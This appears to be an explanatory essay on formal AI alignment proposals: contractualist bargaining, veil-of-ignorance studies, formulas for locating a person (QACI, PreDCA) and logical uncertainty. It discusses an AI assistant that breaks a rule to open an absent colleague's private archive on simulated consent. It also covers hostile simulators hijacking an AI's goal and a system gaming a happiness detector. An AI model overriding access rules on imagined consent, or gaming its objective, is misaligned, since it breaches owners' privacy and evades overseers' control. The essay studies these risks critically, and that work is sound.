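Real negotiations are too slow for an AI that may have to make thousands of decisions a day. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that the AI approximate the agreement ideal bargainers would reach, and spend more effort when more is at stake. The idea comes from research on how people make moral judgments. The methods they propose differ in how the agreement is reached and what it decides.

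| What the agreement settles | Real people bargain | The AI models the bargain | The AI reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | The people affected meet and negotiate | "Virtual bargaining": the AI simulates their negotiation | It follows a precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | Health officials set priorities for scarce resources | It works out how much weight a decision seems to give each person | It applies stored weights, such as equal ones |
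| A rule for many cases | A legislature passes a law | It imagines everyone acting on the rule | It follows a stored rule |

The ideal is the arrangement x with the largest product

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x),

where Δuᵢ(x) is how much person i gains compared with not cooperating. Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. The AI does not search for x directly. It chooses a method m, which leads to an arrangement x_m at a cost C(m, x_m), and it picks the method with the highest expected value of

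Δu₁(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m).

The cost includes computation, the storage of rules and the trouble of consulting people.

In one test story, an AI project assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is traveling and unreachable. With the email, the team can expect a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of secure jobs, including Chloe's, but a rule forbids searching private archives. Suppose that following the rule subtracts 1 and brings nobody any gain, for a total of −1. Simulating a negotiation subtracts 5 and has a 90% chance of finding that Chloe would consent, with gains of 4 for the team and 3 for her. Multiplying the gains gives 12, so the expected value is 0.9 × 12 − 5 = 5.8. This is higher than −1, so the AI simulates the negotiation and opens the archive if she would consent. If the gains were only 1 and 2, the expected value would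 be −3.2, and the AI would follow the rule.

One flaw in the formula is that its result can depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. Nash's solution picks the same arrangement whatever the units, but subtracting a cost removes that advantage. In this invented example, if the AI recorded Chloe's gain as 0.3 instead of 3, the simulation would score −3.92 and the AI would follow the rule, though nothing about Chloe had changed. The product also needs a condition that nobody loses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

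### A test on language models

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They wrote 240 stories about AI agents. In the 120 "hard" stories, such as Chloe's, breaking a rule does little harm and benefits everyone. In the 120 "easy" ones, it does serious harm for a small benefit to one person. Each model answered under four prompts. One told it to answer only yes or no, one to apply simple rules, one to simulate a negotiation, and one to choose between rules and simulation based on the stakes and how unusual the case was.

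The models were nearly perfect on the easy stories under every prompt. On the hard ones, models that applied rules often gave the wrong answer, while those that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that chose their own method mostly used rules for easy stories and more often simulated a negotiation for hard ones, so their answers fell between those of the other two groups in length and accuracy. Letting the model choose helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

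These results show that a prompt can make a model reason in a particular way, and that a model can often identify when extra effort is worthwhile. They are weaker evidence that the answers were right. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and the negotiation prompt told the models to maximize mutual benefit and ignore their other ideas about rights and virtue. The models therefore scored well on a standard the prompt had given them. Nobody asked people in Chloe's position what they would accept. In one of the 130 simpler stories used to develop the prompts, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his absent neighbor's flowerbed with a plastic one. The researchers count this as acceptable, though the neighbor benefits only if Hank shares the money, and nothing in the story requires him to.

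An AI that opens a private archive because it has simulated the owner's consent could also be wrong about the owner, and it works for someone who gains if it finds consent. The prompt told the models to assume that each decision sets no precedent. But Chloe may want an archive that nobody opens for any reason, and a negotiation over a single case leaves out that wish. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying the proposal to center on impartial deliberation. This change would matter most where power is unequal, because bargainers who can do well without an agreement usually get better terms.

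### What people choose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested part of Rawls's theory on real people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analyzed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Participants harvested trees for a small bonus in groups of four, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could help. Each participant chose whether the assistant should follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which in practice helped the people with dense fields, or the principle of helping the people who were worst off. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while those behind the veil learned this afterwards.

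After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The table shows how much the veil multiplied the odds of each choice.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Choosing to help the worst-off | Keeping a choice that no longer paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times | 8.6 times |
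| 2 | 890 | Larger, with the plan registered in advance | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 3 | 891 | A live game with an avatar | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 times | No significant effect |
| 5 | 235 | The labels said only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Studies 2 and 3 give the best estimates because they were much larger. If 40% of people who know which field is theirs choose to help the worst-off, multiplying the odds by 2.6 means that about 63% of people behind a veil would do so. The effect is substantial, but many people behind a veil still choose differently.

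In study 2, 66% of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. This supports Rawls's expectation that people would stand by their choice once the veil lifted. But the comparison somewhat overstates the veil's effect, because the people who knew their field had picked the principle knowing that it helped them, and many of them probably never cared about it. The second round was also hypothetical. And the veil didn't make people more likely to keep the principle of collecting the most trees, which 29% kept after choosing it behind the veil, compared with 33% of those who had known their field.

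Participants also explained their choices. In study 1, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5% and their politics for less than 3%. This counts against the view that people help the worst-off behind a veil only because they fear being the worst-off themselves. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the results, so some may have been justifying a choice they made for other reasons.

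Participants had only two principles to choose from. In earlier experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite, people preferred a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total. All the participants in study 1 lived in the United Kingdom, and the later studies recruited by the same criteria. Their veil was also much thinner than Rawls's. It hid which field they would get, but not their own politics, religion and moral beliefs, which Rawls would have hidden too, so two people who disagree about abortion would still disagree about it behind this veil.

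### An agreement that nobody made

In the best-known objection to Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone, because it is not a contract. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you did not know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is a masterpiece. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed to on Monday.

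Dworkin allowed that hypothetical agreement can still be useful in argument. If poker players find mid-hand that a card is missing, they should abandon the hand, even if the winning player objects. That player would have agreed to this beforehand, but the reason to abandon the hand is that doing so is obviously fair. Imagining an earlier agreement only helps people see this.

Rawls could accept most of this, since he used the veil to work out what fairness requires, not to prove that anyone had made a promise. For an AI, "you would have agreed" can therefore never substitute for "you agreed". Suppose Chloe comes home and finds that the assistant has searched her archive. Its simulation gives her no reason to accept this unless the terms were fair to her, so its designers have to defend the terms as fair. That is easy for a rule against harming bystanders, but much harder for a choice between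 helping the worst-off and producing the most in total, because reasonable people disagree about which is fair.

Gabriel's remedy is to add real consent. He thinks that voting can make principles binding when they otherwise would not be, and that AI systems operating nationally or internationally may need this kind of endorsement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* compares AI systems with unelected public health officials. People have good reason to accept these officials' decisions because elected bodies oversee them and because the officials can justify their decisions in ways that others can challenge. With similar oversight of AI systems, Chloe could complain to someone with the power to change the rule. Either remedy gives up some of the veil's impartiality, because real voters know what they stand to gain.

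Hypothetical agreement handles Rosati's objection better than CEV does. CEV involves a claim about what Fred himself really wants, and he may not recognize that want as his own. Hypothetical agreement involves only the claim that he has no fair complaint, given what the terms would mean for everyone else. Fred can dispute that claim with his present mind, and other people can answer him.

### Who takes part in the agreement

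In Yudkowsky's case of a majority that wants to create and torture sentient beings, an agreement protects the people who object, because they can refuse. It protects the beings only if they count as parties, and they do not exist when the others choose.

The philosophers disagree about whose interests the agreement protects, and the AI proposals inherit their answers. Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual benefit does not cover animals or the unborn, because they have nothing to offer the other parties. Rawls covered future people by not letting the parties know which generation they belong to, but left animals outside his theory of justice. Scanlon considered letting trustees raise objections on behalf of creatures that cannot speak for themselves, so a trustee for hens could object to a small cage.

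A designer could extend the veil so that the parties don't know their species. There are several times as many chickens as people alive today, so the parties would probably restrict factory farming before almost anything else. They would not do so if they knew they were human and cared only about themselves. In Levine and colleagues' formula, designers implicitly make the same decision when they set N, the number of affected agents. The AI ignores gains and losses to any being they leave out.

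Gabriel replies that principles can protect beings who do not help choose them, since people could agree that animals and future generations matter in their own right. He prefers this to relying on present people's concern for their descendants, which probably weakens for more distant generations. As under CEV, these beings would then depend on the generosity of those already taking part, unless the designers include them from the start.

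### Does the description settle the answer?

Rawls openly adjusted his description of the choice until it produced principles that matched people's firmest judgments about justice. He thought this was how moral reasoning should work, but critics can reply that the principles chosen behind the veil then reflect its designer's assumptions. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, also imagined people who did not know who they would be. He had them assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected welfare, and concluded that they would choose the highest average welfare. Rawls denied that they could estimate such chances, so he had them guard against the worst position and reached a rival theory of justice.

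The fifth veil study suggests that small changes in presentation can matter too. When participants saw the same charts of who would get what, but no sentence describing each principle, the veil had no significant effect on their choice. The study was fairly small, so this may be partly chance. The outcomes of bargaining theories also depend on the starting point. If a company keeps full control of its AI when there is no deal, it will accept only terms it prefers to that, and the public will gain less than if it had started as a joint owner.

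Defenders of hypothetical agreement can reply that a description of a fair choice is short and public, so people can read it, propose a different one and see whether the principles change. A ban on actions that benefit nobody follows from almost any description, so people can be more confident in it than in a rule that always favors the worst-off, which depends on Rawls's view of uncertainty. CEV also leaves choices to its designers, but these concern how to change a model of a mind, and outsiders would find them much harder to check.

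### How much idealization remains

Rawls's theory is as hypothetical as CEV, since nobody could forget their own moral beliefs and still reason. But people can do this reasoning themselves beforehand and write down the principles, so the AI has to understand and follow a text instead of extrapolating anyone's mind. Scanlon idealizes only through the word "reasonably", which separates Jones's objection from a viewer's annoyance. Gauthier takes people's considered interests largely as they are and idealizes their skill at bargaining.

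Levine and colleagues rely on idealization most heavily when the AI simulates a negotiation. Their prompt gives the imagined parties perfect information and unlimited time, so the AI has to guess what real people would conclude in those circumstances, much as it would under CEV. But each guess covers only one decision, and the people concerned can often correct it afterwards. Applying a stored rule involves no idealization. Negotiated norms for an AI's role need it only if the negotiation fails and the AI falls back on what people would have agreed to.

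With less idealization, Fred could negotiate a fair agreement that gives him the box without the diamond. Moral mistakes that everyone shares are worse, because no party will object to them. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. A fair agreement among slaveholders would have protected each of them from the others. Only the enslaved had reason to reject it, and they could have done so only if whoever chose the parties had included them.

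## Can a formula pick out particular people?

After designers decide whose values count, they have to tell the AI which part of the world those people are. In ordinary life a name is enough, because the listener knows what a person is and can look around the room. A purely mathematical goal can't rely on that shared knowledge. Christiano's simulated deliberator and Leake's question-answer session both depend on a phrase like "Maya, the researcher in this office". Locating a human means turning that phrase into a mathematical expression that picks out only Maya, whatever concepts the AI has. Ku left this step to her imaginary oracle.

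Researchers have proposed three ways for a formula to pick out a particular person, such as Maya. It could define her as the shortest program that explains recorded data about her, search a model of physics for a file she handled, or identify her as one of the agents who caused the AI to exist.

### Maya as a short program

Christiano wanted to derive his deliberator from data. A project would record what Maya sees and hears, along with scans of her brain, and define H as the simplest program that reproduces the record. The formula would then give H a screen that Maya has never seen and count the output as her reply. Nobody has to find this program, but the definition has to pick out one that models Maya well.

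Definitions like this usually measure simplicity with a universal prior, a probability distribution over computable hypotheses that gives each one less weight the longer its shortest program is. In the basic version, a program p that is L(p) bits long has the weight

w(p) = 2^(−L(p)).

The data then rule out every program that contradicts them. Suppose that a faithful model of Maya and a wrong one both fit the whole record, but the wrong one is 20 bits shorter, about the length of two and a half typed characters. The wrong model then gets 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as much weight, so the faithful one gets less than a millionth of their combined weight.

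More data can reverse this, but only where the two programs disagree. If the wrong program has to guess at yes-or-no facts about Maya's brain that the faithful one predicts, each such fact halves its relative weight. After 20 of them the programs have equal weight, and after 40 the faithful one has about a million times more. Brain scans contain far more than 40 facts, so a crude model would end up with almost no weight. When someone worried that a mind is so fragile that a small error in the model would ruin it, Christiano thought this fragility made a person easier to specify, because a model with an error soon makes predictions that the data contradict.

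The dangerous programs fit all the data but give wrong outputs for other inputs. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes one that contains no separate model of the person. If the universe follows short deterministic laws, the best description of Maya's recorded behavior may be a description of the universe plus directions for finding her scanner in it. A description of her brain would have to cover something like a hundred trillion connections between neurons, while the laws of physics might fit on a few pages. But the formula needs Maya's reply to a computer with unlimited speed, and no such computer exists in that universe. The program would still produce an output, perhaps the scanner's next reading, taken while Maya eats lunch, and the AI would treat it as her considered judgment.

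He also warned that a much more powerful agent might simulate the experiment to predict what the record will show. If that agent controls the person's surroundings, it can also control the results without the person noticing. Changes to the measure of simplicity might fix individual problems, but he saw no general solution.

### A file with Maya attached to it

QACI avoids modeling Maya's mind directly. Its formula searches simulated universes for a file and includes the person only as whatever happened between the question and the answer. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* explains the appeal by comparing files with diamonds. An AI told to maximize diamonds needs a definition of "diamond" that still works after its theory of physics changes, which Orthogonal considers a harder problem than alignment. A file is a string of bits, and that definition never changes. The tradeoff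 is that the human who handled the file controls the AI's goal, so if that person really wanted diamonds, the AI would maximize them.

Leake and Persson specify the search in several steps.

1. Before the session, the project stores a very large file of observations, to help the AI work out where it is. It stores another after generating the question but before launching the AI.
2. The formula looks for a simulated universe that contains the earlier observations, then for the question at a later moment, and requires the later observations to come after the question.
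3. It replaces the question and searches the future of the altered world for the answer.

Finding the answer is harder than finding the question, because nobody knows in advance what the answer will contain. Any file that someone saved later that day might qualify. The formula therefore accepts only a file with a cryptographic signature, a tag of about two billion bits that a deliberately compute-intensive function generates from the answer and the question together. But the program that extracts the answer could in principle compute the signature itself and attach it to a text that no person wrote. Leake and Persson hoped for a formal way to exclude this but did not have one.

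Other details shorten the description of the true location. Directions for reading a particular laptop's memory out of the physics count toward its length only once, and each further search adds only a date and a range of memory. The formula also favors the matching moments closest in time, so that an attacker cannot capture it by making copies of the file later.

Simplicity matters even more here than in the basic prior. Leake and Persson sketch a version that squares each program's weight, so a program 20 bits shorter than another gets 2⁴⁰ times the weight, or about a trillion times. It also divides by running time, so a program that takes a thousand times as long loses as much weight as one ten bits longer.

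### Programs with inhabitants

Some short programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes might contain intelligent life. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Christiano argued that the inhabitants could influence anyone who relies on the universal prior. Applied to Maya, the argument is that the inhabitants of a simple universe acquire enormous computing power and realize that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, such as defining an AI's goal. They write a string of data in a conspicuous place in their own world, where a short program would read it. The string matches Maya's records exactly up to the point where her answer decides the goal. After that, it contains the answer they want.

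The strangers succeed if their program is shorter than the honest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that our physics takes 500 bits to specify and directions to Maya's session take another 250. The strangers' physics also takes 500 bits. Their conspicuous place takes 30 bits to find, and spreading their efforts over a billion possible targets adds another 30. Their total is 560 bits against 750, an advantage of about 10⁵⁷ to one. Their program is shorter because they imitate only the few records that matter to someone's decision, while honest directions have to single out Maya's session from everything that ever happened. But if their physics took 700 bits, the honest program would be ten bits shorter and would win by about a thousand to one. Nobody knows the real figures, so the argument establishes a risk but not its size.

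Under the universal prior, a program that predicts wrongly loses weight, so an AI that keeps observing the world will discount a misleading hypothesis after a limited number of mistakes. This defense of the prior works well for weather forecasting but poorly for H, because the record of Maya ends before the hypothetical part begins, and no observation will ever contradict what the program returns for that part.

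Penalizing slow programs looks more promising, since simulating a universe takes a long time. Under Leake and Persson's rule, 10⁶⁰ steps would add a penalty of about 200 bits, which would cancel the strangers' advantage in the example. However, the honest program also simulates a universe, so it would get a similar penalty. A direct model of Maya's brain would run much faster but might need trillions of bits, so it would still lose.

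The project can also demand more evidence, as QACI does with its files of observations. An impostor would have to reproduce all of them. This would stop an impostor who invents a history, but not one who runs an accurate simulation of ours and changes it at the last moment. Leake and Persson considered scoring whole worlds instead of actions. They hoped the AI would then give little importance to hijacked simulations where it can affect little of the future, but they were not sure this would help.

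### The people who made the AI

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and AI researcher, thinks this weakness comes from treating the observer as outside the physical world. A hypothesis then needs a "bridge rule" that translates the state of the world into what the observer sees. That rule is long in the real world, but attackers can build a simulation in which it is short. For this reason, Kosoy discusses bridge rules and hostile priors together in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

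Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, replace the bridge rule with a general test. Their hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations jointly, and an operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes. A pocket calculator that shows 56 for 7 × 8 performs the multiplication, because it would have shown 54 if the product had been 54. A rock does not, because its state would be the same either way. The test can also find an agent, by checking whether the world would differ if the agent's program had given a different output.

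Kosoy based an alignment proposal on this theory in 2022. She called it PreDCA, after its three stages of precursor detection, classification and assistance.

- Detection finds the precursors, the agents without whose actions the AI would not be running. Maya is one if the AI would not exist had she written different code.
- Classification decides which precursors are the users. Maya's parents are precursors too, and so are the people who funded the project. Kosoy would use measures such as how closely an agent's choices are tied to the AI's existence.
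- Assistance infers the users' utility functions and chooses the policy that serves them best.

As in QACI, the AI cannot improve its score by changing Maya, because she acted before it existed.

For the last stage, Kosoy needs a way to read a utility function off a program G. In Leake's summary, a candidate function U has a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as G, judged by U),

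where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. A goal scores well if it is short and if G is unusually good at achieving it. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that simplicity alone cannot tell a person's desires from their opposites, and this formula can. Almost any random policy does better than Lena at the opposite of what she wants, so the reversed goal earns no credit. "She wants to do exactly what she does" gains nothing either, because a goal that specific is about as long as her behavior is rare.

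The formula achieves this by assuming that people are good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. It could therefore still rank Lena's cake above her health. Several years before PreDCA, Kosoy proposed addressing this problem by modeling people as reasoners with limited time. A patient who trusts homeopathy might take a homeopathic pill when rushed but a conventional one after working out what a clinical trial implies. The inferred goal should then favor the conventional pill, because situations in which people think at length get the most weight.

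Christiano doubted that this could work for real people. He asked what the method would infer from a committee whose members had not yet reached an efficient compromise, and he thought it would have to simulate their further deliberation, as his own proposal does. Another participant objected that nobody could check the result. Researchers can test a prediction of what a person will do next, but they cannot independently measure what the person values, so they would need to get the method right on the first attempt. Kosoy replied that if thousands of scientists could eventually understand the values of an alien species, then mathematicians should be able to formalize the process, as they have partly done for the discovery of physical laws. The comparison assumes that the scientists could notice their mistakes.

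PreDCA has problems too. According to a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the strongest objection to the theory is that its "monotonicity principle" seems to contradict human preferences. The principle says, roughly, that an agent can never consider it a loss when the universe runs an additional computation. But people want some computations never to happen, such as the experiences of someone in agony. Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

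Critics also asked whether simulators could arrange a world in which they qualify as users and Maya does not, for example by erasing or planting evidence. Kosoy expects the procedure to discard such hypotheses before they affect any action. She listed possible holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

### A located stranger

If the formula misidentified the person, the rest of the procedure would still run, and the AI would pursue the resulting goal as competently as the correct one.

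| What the formula finds | What the AI's goal becomes |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, with directions to Maya's scanner | Whatever the scanner recorded next, read as an answer |
| A string written by inhabitants of another universe | What those inhabitants want |
| A copy of the session inside someone's simulation | The reply of a Maya whose surroundings the simulator controls |
| A funder who made the project possible | The funder's preferences, which may conflict with Maya's |
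| Maya, with a goal inferred from her habits | More of what she does now, including what she regrets |

The damage is easy to notice when the AI produces nonsense. But an impostor who wants power would write a goal that looks reasonable, and the project could not compare it with Maya's real answer, because under Christiano's definition and QACI only the formula specifies that answer.

### What people's words point to

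A formula that picks out Maya correctly must also pick out the things she cares about. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, called this the pointers problem in a 2020 post of that name. He argued that human values are a function of variables inside people's models of the world, and that many of these variables are latent, meaning nobody observes them directly. The AI may predict the world better than people do using a model that contains nothing corresponding to those variables.

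Suppose Omar wants the spring in his village to stay pure. The AI's model includes dissolved minerals, bacteria and groundwater flow, but not purity. Omar may mean that the water is safe to drink, that no factory has touched it, or that the spring is as his grandparents knew it. Until now, all three have been true. An AI that chose the first meaning could sterilize the spring and line it with steel. Omar would say the spring had been ruined, because he would be judging it by purity, a variable in his own model.

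Scientists face the same difficulty when they replace a theory. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) gives the example of extending the concept of mass to special relativity. In Newton's physics, mass is a single quantity that plays several roles. Relativity assigns some of those roles to different quantities, so physicists had to decide which one to call mass. They could settle this by convention because nothing they valued depended on the choice of word.

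The formal proposals postpone this problem. In QACI, Maya answers with an expression that scores the AI's actions, and if the score depends on springs or other people, she has to pick them out mathematically too. She gets many hypothetical days to do this, but no better method than the ones above. A seemingly easier approach is to leave a slot in the AI's model of Maya, label it "utility function", and let a learning algorithm fill it. In an exchange about learning values this way, a critic replied that the algorithm would store whatever made its predictions most efficient, regardless of the label.

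Wentworth hopes that many human concepts are natural, so that any capable learner would arrive at them. Wentworth and David Lorell proved a version of this in *Natural Latents* (2025) for two agents who make the same predictions with different internal variables. One agent's variable translates into the other's if separate parts of the world each reveal it and it accounts for everything those parts have in common. The temperature of a well-mixed lake meets both conditions, because a sample from either shore reveals it and, once someone knows it, one sample gives no further information about the other. The proof tolerates small errors in the conditions, which makes it more useful for real concepts.

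Temperature is about the most favorable case. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness* that the boundaries of moral categories are not natural ones for prediction. A learner built only to forecast events has little reason to draw the line between a kind lie and a cruel one where Maya would. One critic of the hope that AIs will converge on human concepts argues that even the physics of heat depends on how observers choose to group microscopic states. Purity and kindness presumably depend much more on human choices, so the theorem probably applies better to the objects people care about than to their reasons for caring.

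### Asking the person in the room

Proposals that rely on living people mostly avoid the problem of identifying them. Coherent blended volition includes whoever joins the discussion, and the Habermas Machine's participants identified themselves by typing. Norms that people negotiate for an AI's role take effect through people who can complain in person. For example, Omar can object to the steel lining when he sees it, even if no one has defined purity.

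Proposals that rely on messages from living people exclude the dead and the unborn, and everyone else has limited time to take part. The AI also still has to know which messages are theirs. One contributor to an alignment forum considered a system that learns a person's wishes from a fixed channel, such as their Facebook posts. An attacker could take over the account, and even a perfect method of pointing at the person's brain would not help if someone had manipulated the person. The formal proposals set their session in the past or in a hypothetical setting partly to avoid these problems.

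Designers can also rely on concepts that the AI has learned. Current language models can usually identify a person from a name and a few details, so a developer could write "do what Maya would want on reflection". But the learned concept may fail when an AI optimizes for it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once suggested training a system to recognize human happiness and rewarding it for what it recognized. Critics replied that a powerful system would fill the world with easily made mechanical faces that triggered the recognizer, and Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. A learned concept of Maya would need to stay accurate when an AI searches for the easiest way to produce whatever counts as her approval.

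A machine might also form different concepts from the same lessons. Children learn to share partly because evolution gave them a disposition to return favors, which a machine would probably lack. The researcher Kaj Sotala suggested that human concept learning may follow fairly simple rules. If an AI copied those rules, its concepts might generalize as people's do. An AI with exactly Maya's concepts would know what she means by fairness. It might not care about fairness, but knowing what she means would be enough to write the specification.

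De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, addresses a related problem. People care about far more than they can show by their actions, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. He argues that human values have a rational structure in which some generate others, so an AI could infer values from other values as well as from behavior. If Omar wants his grandchildren to know the village as he did, an AI could infer that he would object to the steel lining, though he has never said so. The approach assumes that the AI has found Omar and can describe his reasons in terms he would accept.

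Christiano eventually recommended relying very little on a weak description of a person. In his view, designers should use a formula for a mind, or language, to give the AI an indirect instruction, such as doing whatever people want, rather than to define values. The AI would then ask people what they want when it needs to know. A rough description is good enough for this because someone who is roughly the right person can correct the next mistake. It is not good enough for an AI that acts once on a fixed formula.

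Kosoy has continued with the formal approach, developing PreDCA into "physicalist superimitation" by 2023 and later into "computational superimitation", in which the AI would pursue its user's goals more capably than the user could. When a commenter worried that she and Appel might decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence, she replied that she did hope to build one on this basis, but only after much more theory and extensive checks of its assumptions. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have used any of these formulas to pick out a real person.

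## Can an AI act on values it cannot compute?

Even with a formula that picked out Maya correctly, the AI would not know what she would conclude. No real machine can run her deliberation, so the AI has to act on its beliefs about the result, and it could do great harm if those beliefs are bad.

### A distant digit of pi

The definition of pi determines its 10³⁰th decimal digit, but nobody has computed that digit, so someone betting that it is a 7 should put the chance at about one in ten. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, before one has computed it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it, because it requires reasoners to be certain of everything that follows from their assumptions. A reasoner would have to give the 7 a probability of 0 or 1.

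A little reasoning can sometimes reduce this kind of uncertainty. A randomly chosen number near 10¹⁰⁰⁰ has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being prime. If a quick check shows that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the chance rises to about 1 in 600, without any new observation of the world. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the digit of pi.

Some parts of Maya's verdict are probably easy to predict and others hard. An AI could be nearly sure that she would not want everyone dead, just as anyone can see that a number ending in 4 is not prime. How she would weigh insect welfare against great art after a thousand years may be as hard to guess as the digit.

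### Two possible goals

Suppose an AI is 70% sure that its definition yields the utility function U₁ and 30% sure that it yields U₂. The AI can take act A, act B or a cautious act C, or it can first compute which function is correct and then take whichever of A and B is right.

| Choice | Score if U₁ is correct | Score if U₂ is correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 |
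| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Work out the answer first, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Work out the answer first, at a cost of 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

C is a better choice than A, even though A is best under the likelier hypothesis, U₁, because C is nearly as good if U₁ is correct and much better if U₂ is. Working out which hypothesis is correct is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than 2. Otherwise the AI should choose C.

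A partial answer can also be useful. Suppose a quick estimate identifies the correct function 90% of the time. If the estimate is U₁, the AI becomes about 95% sure of U₁ and takes A. If the estimate is U₂, the AI becomes only 79% sure of U₂, because it initially thought U₁ was more likely, and it takes C. The expected score is 9.02, so the estimate is worth making if doing so lowers the score by less than about 1.

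The AI also has reason to keep its options open. If working out the answer reduces the value of the outcome by 3 today but will reduce it by only 1 next year, and a year's delay reduces it by 0.5, then waiting gives 8.5, which is better than C, provided A and B are both still possible in a year. An AI in this position should avoid irreversible acts and protect the resources it may need later.

This is encouraging, since an AI that did not yet know its goal would mostly be careful and think harder. But the example includes a cautious act that does well under both functions, and there may not always be one. The AI also stops being cautious once it is more than 80% sure of U₁, because A then beats C, and an overconfident AI could reach 80% too early.

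The AI's choice also depends on the units each hypothesis uses. If U₂ gave B a score of 1,000, B would have an expected score of 300 and the AI would choose it, even though it thinks U₂ is probably wrong. Christiano's usual answer is to have the deliberator score acts between 0 and 1, so that no hypothesis can determine the choice just by using large numbers.

The example also assumes that one of the candidates is correct. If the only candidates are a universe of paperclips and a universe of staples, a cautious AI might fill half the universe with each.

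### Uncertainty about which values are correct

The agent in this example is a simple case of a value learner, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. It has many candidate utility functions and assigns each a probability that changes with the evidence. In simplified notation, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ P(w | a) × [P(U₁ | w) U₁(w) + P(U₂ | w) U₂(w) + …],

where the sum runs over possible courses of events w, and P(U₁ | w) is how likely U₁ is to be correct given what the AI would have observed in w.

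The formula uses probabilities about values but doesn't explain how to get them. When the goal is the output of a computation, the AI needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, including facts about programs it cannot run.

### A market in mathematical claims

The best-known method for doing this is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long-running computations, and refines the probabilities over time (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *Logical Induction*, 2016).

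"Logical Induction" treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The probability on a given day is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell the share, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. Roughly, the prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits using a fast (polynomial-time) strategy while risking only a limited amount.

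The digits of pi show why this produces sensible beliefs. Suppose the market charged 50 cents for every share in "the nth digit of pi is 7". A trader could sell one share for each digit, collect 50 cents each time, and pay out $1 about one time in ten. The trader would make an average of 40 cents per digit, so the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices for distant digits must approach 10 cents unless there is a fast way to predict those digits.

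Many useful properties follow from this condition. In the limit, a statement can't have a higher probability than any statement it implies. For example, the claim that Maya would forbid all lies would end up no more likely than the claim that she would forbid a particular lie. Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones, which suits an AI that has reason to keep thinking. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account by Garrabrant and colleagues, adds that logical inductors outpace the process that proves statements for them, so they can come to expect a result before anyone has proved it.

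These guarantees hold only in the long run. An algorithm could set absurd prices for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit in that time. The condition doesn't show whether an AI is past such a period. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice.

Another limitation is especially serious for Maya's verdict because it is a single result. A trader can profit again and again from the same mistake about the digits of pi, since there are so many of them. But a trader who notices that the verdict is mispriced may have only one bet to make, and that bet pays nothing until somebody works out the answer. The market can still make the AI's beliefs about the verdict consistent with one another, but it does little to make them accurate by any particular date.

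### Estimates that no fast method can beat

Kosoy developed another approach in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), which treats an estimate as the output of an approximation algorithm. Roughly, an estimator is optimal for a class of problems if no other fast algorithm has a noticeably smaller average error as the problems grow. This standard is reasonable for a reasoner with limited time because it requires only the best that such a reasoner could do.

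Such estimators exist for some classes of problems and probably not for others. They exist, for example, when someone can produce questions together with their answers. A teacher who cannot factor large numbers can still write factoring exercises by multiplying two primes and keeping them as the answer. A learner can then train on any number of solved examples.

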